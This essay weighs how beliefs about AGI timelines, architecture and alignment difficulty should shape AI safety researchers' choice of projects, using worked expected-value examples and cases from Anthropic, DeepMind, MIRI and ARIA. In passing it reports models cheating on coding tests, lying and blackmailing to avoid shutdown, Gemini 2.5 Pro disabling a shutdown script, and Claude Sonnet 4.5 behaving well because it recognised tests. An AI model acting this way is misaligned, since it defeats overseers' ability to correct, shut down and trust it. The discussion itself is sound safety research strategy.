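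The events of 2025 fit the slow-takeoff picture fairly well. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, reports that early in the year several companies' models cheated on coding tests or lied, and most of them would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Later models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Anthropic nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour with some fairly simple training data. Leike calls the audits very imperfect. Anthropic was also founded by people worried about AI risk, so this isn't a clean test of what an ordinary industry would do. Still, the improvement suggests that companies will fix failures they can see.

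In the worked example, suppose companies will produce three-quarters of project A's results whether or not the researcher helps. A's value then drops to 1 in the short-timeline world and 1.25 in the long one, so B is at least as good at every *p*. If nobody else will do the work, A keeps its original values and the break-even probability stays at 0.5. The researcher could also do the quarter of A that companies would neglect, an option the example leaves out.

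People disagree about how much a slow takeoff helps. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development. Critics in the comments thought the essay relied too heavily on a very fast takeoff. If roughly human-level AI exists for several years before superintelligence, people can study when it turns against them, test remedies and use it for safety research. One critic thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

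Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that going slowly doesn't remove the basic difficulty. He compared it to raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn down a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, its keepers have to generalize correctly from the harmless young dragon to the adult, and they get only one try. The reply was that some generalizations are easy; for example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. If AIs start wanting to seize power long before they could succeed, people can catch weak ones trying and find out which remedies work.

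So takeoff speed affects the choice of project more for the critics than for Yudkowsky, because they expect the extra years of a slower takeoff to make experiments on weaker systems much more useful. Yudkowsky doubts that even two-thirds of the solutions found in those experiments would still work on more powerful systems, and he thinks two-thirds would not be enough.

Yudkowsky granted in the comments on *The Problem* that different beliefs might call for a different policy. If a couple more years of testing would solve the technical problem, but companies won't wait that long voluntarily, campaigners could aim for a limited delay, which should be easier to get than a worldwide shutdown. Someone could switch from seeking a shutdown to seeking a delay without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

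### Forecasting the architecture instead of the date

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. When Wentworth argued that timelines rarely matter for research, Daniel Paleka replied that they are strongly correlated with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones, which does matter. The models will probably be similar if AGI arrives within ten years, but may not be if it takes ten to thirty. Interpretability methods that work on transformers could fail completely on another design, for reasons unrelated to deception. Paleka thought that, of Anthropic's 2022 interpretability findings, only the work on superposition (the idea that networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns) had a chance of carrying over.

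Wentworth agreed that the architecture is highly relevant and thought that evidence about it was the main benefit of timelines research. But he concluded that timeline forecasters should mostly forecast the architecture instead, or at least the properties of the first system to take off.

Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, argued that the date is useful evidence about architecture. If AGI is close, he reasoned, it will probably resemble current deep learning, because nobody will have time to invent and develop an alternative. Wentworth answered that the two are correlated only because the architecture that takes off first determines when AGI arrives. He would accept only the narrower argument that the time today's architecture needs to reach AGI affects whether something else gets there first.

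Jermyn then gave a counterexample in which humanity permanently loses the ability to make computer chips tomorrow. His timeline would become much longer for a reason unrelated to architecture, but his forecast of the architecture would also change, because researchers would have time to discover designs that are more efficient in theory but far from usable today. This seems right, and a deliberate slowdown by governments could have the same effect. But it only shows that dates give some information about architecture. An interpretability researcher with good direct evidence about how future models will work gains little from inferring it from a date, though they still need the date to judge whether their results will be ready in time.

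Thane Ruthenis warned in the same thread that working out which architecture will take off first may give AI companies easily tested ideas for improving their models.

Steven Byrnes's work shows how much a belief about architecture can affect a researcher's choice of project. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more as the human brain does, eventually will. He guesses that training it might take only one consumer gaming graphics card. Once this approach looks at all relevant to AGI, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take at most about two years and at most about 30 person-years of research. (In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years.) If he is right, safety researchers have to prepare while the approach still looks obscure, so Byrnes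 studies how brains work.

He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance treat language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. His main evidence against this view is that the human brain exists and nobody yet understands its learning algorithm. This suggests that another approach is possible, but it doesn't show that language models will fail, and he says he won't argue that they will.

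Byrnes puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away, but he studies brains mainly because of the kind of AGI he expects. He would lose that reason if he came to expect language models to reach AGI in 15 years, even though 15 years is in the middle of his range. Expecting brain-like AGI in three years would only make his work more urgent.

### How hard alignment is

Anthropic set out the connection between difficulty and research priorities in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It described three scenarios:

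- **Optimistic:** Existing methods are already mostly sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which an AI helps train a model by judging its answers against written principles. The main remaining risks are misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic might move some of its effort to helping policymakers.
- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. At the easier end, improving methods like Constitutional AI achieves a lot. At the harder end, the best bet may be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand.
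- **Pessimistic:** Nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Researchers should then collect the evidence for this and use it to persuade the world not to build one.

Each scenario favours different work without any change in the date. Applied to the worked example, they might look like this:

| What alignment needs | Work that becomes more attractive | Change to the example | Break-even *p* |
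|---|---|---|---|
| Little beyond existing methods | Refining those methods, preventing misuse | B's values halve, to 0.5 and 4 | None, because A is always better |
| A large effort, to which both projects contribute | Either | None | 0.5 |
| New understanding, because existing methods fail on very capable AI | Interpretability, basic theory | A's values halve, to 2 and 2.5 | 0.85 |
| More than anyone can achieve | Evidence for a halt | Both projects fall close to 0 | Neither is worth choosing |

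The 0.85 comes from setting A's new expected value equal to B's:

$$2.5 - 0.5p = 8 - 7p \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{5.5}{6.5} \approx 0.85$$

A researcher whose estimate of *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 would normally switch from B to A. If they also believe that existing methods will fail on very capable AI, they should stay with B, which still leads by 3.8 to 2.2 at *p* = 0.6. In the first row, the researcher should choose A even if AGI is certain to come late.

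The halving is as invented as the other numbers, so this example shows a way to compare beliefs but doesn't prove that difficulty usually matters more than the date. At *p* = 0.6, the researcher's view of difficulty has to lower A's value by at least 14% for B to remain the better choice. At *p* = 0.9, it has to lower A's value by almost 60%. If alignment is so hard that both projects lose half their value, the break-even probability doesn't change, because, as with personal fit, only a change in the ratio between the projects' values affects the choice.

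Anthropic said in 2023 that it would spread its research over several scenarios, with most attention to the intermediate ones, where safety research is most likely to change the outcome. However, the most pessimistic scenario could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes every test might be safe or might just be good at passing tests. Anthropic thought interpretability had the best chance of telling these two cases apart. That makes it valuable for learning how difficult alignment is, as well as a possible solution.

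### Two current views from one company

By late 2025, Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what the evidence implied. Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. In his view, people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. He thinks people will be able to check that AI's work because it will be in their own field. He therefore wants to automate alignment research, and he values projects that make progress measurable, such as better audits. He admits that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little headway.

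Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned and that automating the research is a very good plan. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that people haven't yet faced the problems that would make alignment hard. They can still understand what models do by reading transcripts, and the misaligned models they have caught were bad at hiding their misalignment.

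He is still most worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a business for years, because it rewards an AI for gathering resources and power. At the start of 2024, he gave a 20–25% chance that this would be catastrophic. He has since lowered his estimate of the chance that learning to predict text would alone make a model misaligned, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

Hubinger wants people to work on the hard problems before AI can take over the research. He expects automation to be gradual, so people will probably still have to do much of the work when those problems appear. An AI that does research also needs aligning, and people can't direct or judge its research if they have never tried the problems themselves. A race between companies might also leave the AI too little time at the end. His next priority is to build "model organisms" of the long-task problem, which are models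 that researchers give a known flaw so that they can check whether their methods find and fix it.

Whether a researcher finds Leike or Hubinger more convincing could therefore sway their choice between an automated-auditing project and a model organism of long-task training, even if they don't know when either man expects AGI. The two differ less in practice than the titles of their pieces suggest, though, since both want better tests and automated research, and Leike commented on Hubinger's draft.

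Almost everything on Hubinger's list involves experiments with real models, so believing that alignment is hard doesn't automatically favour foundational theory. In the worked example, the third row of the table applies only if the difficulty hurts project A more than it hurts project B.

Other people draw different conclusions from similar evidence. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the rising stakes. He lists resistance to adversarial attacks among the unsolved problems, so a researcher who shares his view has a good reason to work on it now. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%,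 because the risk depends so much on how hard people try. If he is right, building political support could be as good a choice as A or B.

Geoffrey Irving, whose work on debate Shlegeris discussed, told Tom Reed (2026) in June that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. His new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected research ideas, although a timeline that short might seem to favor improving what the leading companies already do. Irving thinks the companies' broadly similar plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. His view of those plans seems to influence his choice of projects at least as much as his timeline does.

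### When difficulty and the date can't be separated

Sometimes the important comparison is between the work remaining and the time left. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), the author guesses that the field has done about 10–20% of what alignment requires. On the author's timeline, the field won't finish before superintelligence arrives, so the essay proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and buying some time. The author says in the comments that writing the essay strongly pushed them towards mentoring and helping to build the field.

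A rough calculation shows when that conclusion holds. It assumes that progress is proportional to the total work done, and that both the total and the yearly amount keep growing at the field's past rate of 21% a year. A field that is 20% done would then need about eight and a half more years, and one that is 10% done would need about twelve. If the growth rate immediately doubled to 42%, these times would fall to about six and eight years.

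In this model, doubling the field's growth rate lets it finish in time only if AGI arrives roughly six to twelve years from now, depending on how much is already done. If AGI is three years away, the field would be too late even with the faster growth, and if AGI is 20 years away, it would finish in time without it. The real boundaries are less sharp, because unfinished work can still reduce the risk. An estimate of difficulty is therefore of little use here without an estimate of the date, and vice versa.

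### Why the beliefs change together

People who revise their timelines usually revise other beliefs too. For example, METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that AGI may come sooner, but it also makes it more likely that AGI will come from today's kind of model and that progress will be fast once AI does most of the research. A researcher who read it and moved from B to A might give shorter timelines as the reason, even though the evidence about architecture alone would have been enough.

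Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AGI arrives later. First, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Software improves fastest and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software improvements, while a later one would probably depend more on chip production, which is slower. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, AGI takes longer to arrive and progress afterwards is slower too.

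A slower takeoff would make alignment easier in some ways. Many plans use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities jump. But Forethought also argues that early AGI could be safer in one respect, because it is more likely to be built the way current models are. Current models learn from human writing and so acquire a deep understanding of human values, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. An AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games would be much harder to teach. Forethought still thinks the overall risk of an AI takeover is probably lower if AGI comes late.

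Hubinger's main worry weakens the argument that early AGI will be safer. If companies do enough reinforcement learning on long tasks, language models could come to resemble the strategy-game player without any change in architecture, and this could happen within a short timeline.

These correlations also depend on why a person expects a late date, so you can't infer someone's view of takeoff from their long timelines alone. Byrnes thinks AGI could be 25 years away but still expects a sharp takeoff, because he thinks the missing discovery will be powerful as soon as somebody makes it. A treaty that delayed AGI by ten years wouldn't show that improving AI is difficult, so Forethought's second reason wouldn't apply.

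"Takeoff speed" has a similar problem. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* (2026), Larsen complains that people attach other claims to the term, for instance that in a slow takeoff the public will have recognized the danger or alignment will be much easier. He would rather hear dates for specific milestones, such as the automation of coding and of all AI research, and the time between them. One reader objected that whether progress is smooth or abrupt has been among the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years, and that asking for dates would reduce it to shallow forecasting. The dates are useful for choosing a project, but Shlegeris's argument also depends on what other people will notice and work on between the milestones, which a researcher has to forecast separately.

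### Changing one belief at a time

To find out which belief is responsible for a change of project, a researcher can change each one separately and then change them together. Suppose project A improves a technique for today's kind of model, so that it is worth more if AGI resembles those models:

| Value of project A | Short-timeline world | Long-timeline world |
|---|---|---|
| AGI resembles today's models | 4.5 | 6 |
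| AGI is built differently | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that it resembles today's models | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 4 | 5 |

The averages equal Project A's original values, and Project B is still worth 1 or 8, whatever the architecture. The averages already include the correlation between date and architecture, because similar models are more likely in the short-timeline world. A researcher who changes only *p* should therefore keep these values the same, because adjusting them would count the correlation twice.

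Now suppose a researcher at *p* = 0.4 becomes certain that AGI will resemble today's models. That is evidence for an early arrival, so *p* should rise too, to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.52$$

| What the researcher changes | *p* | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 4.6 | 5.2 | B, by 0.6 |
| Only the date | 0.52 | 4.5 | 4.4 | A, by 0.1 |
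| Only the architecture | 0.40 | 5.4 | 5.2 | A, by 0.2 |
| Both | 0.52 | 5.2 | 4.4 | A, by 0.8 |

Either change alone is just enough to put A ahead, and together they make A clearly better. About half of the shift towards A comes from the architecture, though the researcher might describe it all as a response to shorter timelines. If they instead became certain that AGI would be built differently, *p* would fall to 0.21 and B would lead by about 3.

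The same numbers can test Wentworth's advice to forecast the architecture directly. At *p* = 0.4, learning the architecture for certain before choosing a project would gain a researcher about 0.5 on average, while learning whether AGI will arrive within five years would gain 1.2. Wentworth's advice would still be right if evidence about architecture is much easier to get than evidence about the date. It may be, because researchers can examine how companies' newest models work but can't observe in advance when AGI will arrive.

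## Which projects hold up across timelines, and where does the date decide?

Most researchers have to choose a project before they know when AGI will arrive or how it will work. But some projects are good choices under most plausible answers to those questions, and a researcher who finds one needs a forecast less.

### Five tests of a project

Five questions help to find such a project, and each bears on the values in the worked example:

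1. How long is the lead time? A long one lowers the project's value in the short-timeline world.
2. Are partial results useful? If people can use half of the project, an early AGI destroys only part of its value.
3. Does the project depend on today's model designs? If it does, its results may not apply to the models people build later, which lowers its value in the long-timeline world.
4. Can the researcher postpone it without loss? If so, they can do something more urgent first and return to it if AGI hasn't arrived.
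5. Do the skills transfer? A researcher who has learned something useful elsewhere loses less when a forecast turns out to be wrong.

The fourth question differs from the others because an excellent project may still be the wrong one to start now if it can easily wait.

The table applies the tests to five kinds of work, drawing mainly on two research agendas from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's overall approach, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains its interpretability team's change of direction. The entries in italics are judgements that neither agenda settles.

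| Kind of work | Lead time | Are partial results useful? | Does it depend on today's designs? | Can it wait? | Do the skills transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of current models | Weeks or months for a narrow question; complete reverse-engineering is far off | Yes, in safety audits | *Heavily* | Sometimes, if today's models are poor test cases | Yes, to auditing and monitoring |
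| Evaluations for dangerous behaviour | *Months* | Yes, one test can inform a decision about safeguards | *Little, but tests go out of date* | *No, if a release is close* | *Yes* |
| Methods for supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors | *Years, with smaller improvements sooner* | Yes, as one safeguard among several | *Somewhat* | *Partly* | *Yes* |
| Foundational research | Long | *Only if the pieces are useful separately* | *Little, if it concerns agents in general* | *Badly, if each step needs the one before* | *Mathematical skills do* |
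| Mentoring new researchers | *Months for a first project, years for an independent researcher* | Yes, supervised projects produce results | *Little* | *Badly, since newcomers later train others* | *Yes, newcomers can change topic* |

An audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much a partial result in interpretability can achieve. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% on the company's existing alignment tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at the company subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The team had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts and understood very little else about what was happening inside the model.

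The same episode shows how evaluations go out of date. A behavioural test needs no knowledge of a model's architecture, so it should work on a new design, but it can stop measuring alignment once models learn to recognise it. Tests of dangerous capabilities could also go out of date. Shah and colleagues say a company can argue that a model needs no special safeguards because it fails a set of dangerous tasks, but they warn that this argument may soon stop applying. People who write evaluations should therefore expect to keep rewriting them.

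Interpretability methods can also fail without any change of architecture. Some standard techniques already fail on models that reason at length before answering, because it is hard to trace an effect through thousands of randomly sampled words. The researchers' skills last longer than their methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the Google DeepMind team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After the team rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its internals.

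Methods for supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors, such as debate between AIs, aim to help people reach the judgement they would make if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think. Better models will make debate experiments more informative, which is a reason to leave some for later. But Shah and colleagues worry that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and researchers can study that now.

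*What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asks what a company should do if an AI could replace one of its top researchers by 2027. It assumes that interpretability and the supervision of stronger AI will keep improving, but that neither will see a major breakthrough within two or three years or be enough by itself to justify confidence in a model. The essay puts strong evaluations in its most urgent group of measures, since a company also needs them to check whether its other safeguards work. This is a deliberately cautious planning assumption about supervision, so it doesn't show that work on supervision is useless if AGI comes early.

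Mentoring can produce useful research sooner than people often assume. Several examples in the interpretability agenda come from projects that the DeepMind team supervised through MATS. In one project, two fellows found a way to stop a model from learning an unwanted pattern in its training data without changing the data. The project produced a usable method and gave both fellows research experience.

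Evaluations and mentoring seem to hold up best across the whole table. Foundational research would suffer most from an early date, unless AI can finish it. Complete reverse-engineering of today's models looks worse when both columns are considered together, because it may not be ready if AGI comes early and may apply to the wrong models if AGI comes late.

### A third project

Suppose the researcher in the worked example finds a project C, which does basic research on a problem that developers already have. It yields 3 in the short-timeline world and 7 in the long one. Its expected value is

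$$V_C = 3p + 7(1-p) = 7 - 4p$$

C is better than B when 7 − 4*p* > 8 − 7*p*, which means *p* > 1/3, and better than A when 7 − 4*p* > 5 − *p*, which means *p* < 2/3.

| *p* | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 6.6 | B |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | C |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | C |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 | C |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | A |

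C is the best choice at intermediate probabilities because it is close to the best project in both worlds, though it is the best in neither. Choosing wrongly between A and B gives a regret of 3, while choosing C gives a regret of 1 in either world, so C has the smallest worst-case regret.

With C available, the researcher chooses it whether *p* is 0.4 or 0.6. Better information about the date is also worth less. At *p* = 0.5, learning the truth before choosing would gain the researcher 1, compared with 1.5 when only A and B were available. Evidence that moves the estimate to 0.4 or 0.6 was worth 0.3 and is now worth nothing, because it no longer changes the choice.

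Forecasters who disagree strongly should still choose different projects. Someone with Ord's *p* of 0.2 should choose B, and someone with a *p* of 0.8 should choose A. But each would lose only 0.4 by choosing C, compared with 1.8 by choosing the other's project.

Worst-case regret is a poor rule for choosing between projects, though. Suppose C yielded 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 7. Its worst-case regret would be 2, still below the 3 for A and B, but at every value of *p* either A or B would have a higher expected value. Someone who always minimised worst-case regret would pick this weaker C even if they were 95% sure AGI was more than five years away, when its expected value would be 5.8 and B's would be 7.65.

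Splitting time evenly between A and B has the same weakness. It yields 2.5 in the short-timeline world and 6.5 in the long one, the average of the two projects in each case. It therefore ties with them at *p* = 0.5 and does worse than one of them at every other *p*. Project C beats the split by 0.5 in both worlds. Real splits may do worse, since people lose time switching between projects, or better, if what they learn on one helps with the other.

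### Why a whole field should still spread out

The arithmetic for splitting changes when a hundred people have to divide themselves between projects, because the hundredth person on a project usually adds less than the first. Suppose a project's output grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. At *p* = 0.4, putting all 100 researchers on B produces

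$$5.2\sqrt{100} = 52$$

while the best division, with 44 on A and 56 on B, produces

$$4.6\sqrt{44} + 5.2\sqrt{56} \approx 69$$

The field does a third better when its researchers work on different projects, even though they all agree that B is the better project for one person working alone.

If everyone then moves to *p* = 0.6, the best division becomes 57 on A and 43 on B, so only 13 of the 100 people should switch. A field therefore responds gradually to news about timelines, much as Cook and Corlouer's funder does, although a lone researcher would switch projects entirely in response to the same news.

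For an individual, where everyone else works matters more. When 44 people work on A and 56 on B at *p* = 0.4, the next person adds about 0.35 on either, so they may as well choose by personal fit. If 80 people were on A and 20 on B, the next person would do more good on B, even at *p* = 0.6. The square root is an assumption, and some projects need a minimum number of people before they produce anything, which is a reason not to spread people across too many projects.

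A diverse field needs diminishing returns within each approach to justify it, in addition to the reason people often give, that different approaches fail for different reasons. Suppose a whole field working on one approach has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and half the field has a 10% chance. If the field splits evenly between two independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, which is slightly worse. If half the field could instead achieve a 15% chance, splitting would raise the total to about 28%.

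### Two decisions at Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that it will exist by 2030. Some approaches could eventually give strong theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they will be ready in time. Rougher, more experimental approaches will be ready sooner. Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, which their company could put into practice quickly if it had to, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies already build models.

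A plausible early date is enough to produce this preference. Someone who moved their median from 2035 to 2045 could still follow the same reasoning if they couldn't rule out 2030. The paper counts a system as AGI only if it matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Less capable systems could require the same measures sooner.

If DeepMind did rule out 2030, it would lose its stated reason for the anytime approach but would probably keep much of the work. Shah and colleagues also assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly when companies increase computing power and research effort gradually. That would let researchers test safety measures on each generation of models and correct them for the next. They favour research areas with experimental support. They also think slower research, such as agent foundations, the science of deep learning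 and formal mathematical methods, deserves investment alongside a frontier company's main approach. The field example would support that division of effort.

The interpretability team's decision depended less on the date. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes its move to work that researchers can check on today's models. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making AGI go well, then looks for a measurable task that tracks progress on it.

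Google DeepMind gives two reasons for wanting results within about ten years. The first is that research moves faster when people can test their ideas along the way, which the team thinks would be true even if AGI were 20 years off. The second is that the team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it especially values work that would produce results by then. It thinks either reason alone would justify some of its new approach.

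Its recent experience probably mattered more than either. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. It improved their technical scores without learning whether they were useful. When it tested them on practical tasks, a prediction that they would produce more reliable classifiers was mostly wrong. There is also little sign that the company's timeline changed much, since two to five years from late 2025 is consistent with the earlier paper's "plausible by 2030".

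A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Two famous successes don't show how often such open-ended work pays off. The team also allows open-ended exploration, usually for about two weeks before someone has to find a way to test the ideas. If AGI is three years away, the objection has little force, because a discovery on Newton's scale would take too long to apply. If AGI is 20 years away, the commenter and the team would still disagree about how science makes progress.

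### When faster progress made a project unnecessary

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as safety-critical engineering under mathematical guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, wrote that because frontier AI was progressing so quickly, ARIA would no longer fund specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools and would make the tools themselves broader and more powerful.

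ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* says £18 million was redirected from training such systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed a general-purpose workflow, but its confidence in the overall vision did not change.

This is the clearest documented case of pace deciding a choice of project. But the milestone that mattered was presumably when general-purpose models could do the specialised systems' job, which could happen long before AGI. A researcher who expected AGI in 2045 would have had the same reason to stop. The tools also passed a test that the specialised systems failed, because better models make the tools more useful and the specialised systems redundant.

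### How much time mattered to MIRI

MIRI did foundational research for years before moving towards policy and public communication. In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that research would continue, but at a lower priority than persuading governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

Time was part of the reason. MIRI had become more pessimistic that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and were evidence that AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how far away AGI was. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, including one answer of 52 years.

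But Bourgon wrote that MIRI's outlook was grim mainly because people understood far less about aligning smarter-than-human AI than they needed to. MIRI thought most of the field was working on topics that avoided the central difficulties. MIRI had begun its own large research push in 2017. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, said the push had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, well before ChatGPT appeared.

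The other new development was that the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected, and their reactions seemed reasonable. MIRI still thought a policy effort was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. If policymakers had shown no interest, MIRI might not have moved into policy, even with the same timeline and view of alignment.

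MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarized all this as growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment "in time" and growing hope for international agreements. That summary makes the date sound more important than the full explanation does. A problem might not be solved in time because the deadline is close or because the problem is enormous, and MIRI meant both. Soares and Yudkowsky did not think a later date would be enough. They thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

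The worked example can show why people who think research needs more time might choose policy. So far it has treated *p* as fixed, but a campaign for a halt tries to lower it. Lowering *p* by one percentage point adds 0.07 to the expected value of one researcher's work on B and 0.01 to that of work on A. If 100 people are working on B and returns don't diminish, that adds 7 in total, more than the 4.6 that one researcher can expect from project C when *p* = 0.6. But a full percentage point is a lot for one person to achieve, and the gain is smaller if, as MIRI believed, most of the field is working on the wrong problems.

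In a footnote to the announcement, a colleague at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research remained the organisation's main advantage beyond the short term and that MIRI should do more technical work in support of regulation, such as on safety standards. Such work resembles project C more than pure theory or a public campaign. MIRI reported that its agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue its work independently, so the change of strategy did not end that research. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

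Pessimism about early dates can also lead to the opposite choice. *Gearing Up for Long Timelines in a Hard World* describes the research plan of someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed if alignment is hard and AGI comes soon, and who therefore works on the case where alignment is hard but AGI comes late. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* makes the general argument that if nothing can reduce the risk in the near term, researchers should take on longer projects whatever their timelines, even projects they will probably never finish.

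In the worked example, this would cut A's value in the short-timeline world from 4 to 1, making B at least as good as A at every *p*. The argument is valid, but it requires that *nothing* useful is available soon. MIRI was just as pessimistic about technical work but drew a different conclusion because it saw a chance, however small, of slowing AI down. Someone deciding between the two plans would learn more from studying the prospects of an international agreement than from a better forecast of AGI.

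### Asking researchers directly

No published survey appears to ask alignment researchers whether a different AGI date would change their project. Such a survey would be practical, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Without one, the guess that 25–50% of safety researchers would find better timeline estimates quite useful for choosing problems remains untested.

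In an online discussion of how changes of belief would affect people's work, one alignment researcher considered how a shorter or longer timeline would change theirs. They often plan around the date by which they see a 10% chance of transformative AI. If their whole timeline halved, their work would probably not change much. They would care more about having influence with the companies building AGI, but they were already well placed for that. If the timeline doubled, they might turn to less conventional alignment theory. Learning that the first AGI would differ more from today's models would push them in the same direction, towards more general work.

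The researcher also warned that the effect of any such change would depend on the argument that caused it, because the argument would change other beliefs too. A useful survey would therefore need to ask about the date and the design of AGI separately. It would also need to cover both earlier and later dates, since this researcher's project was more likely to change if AGI turned out to be further away.
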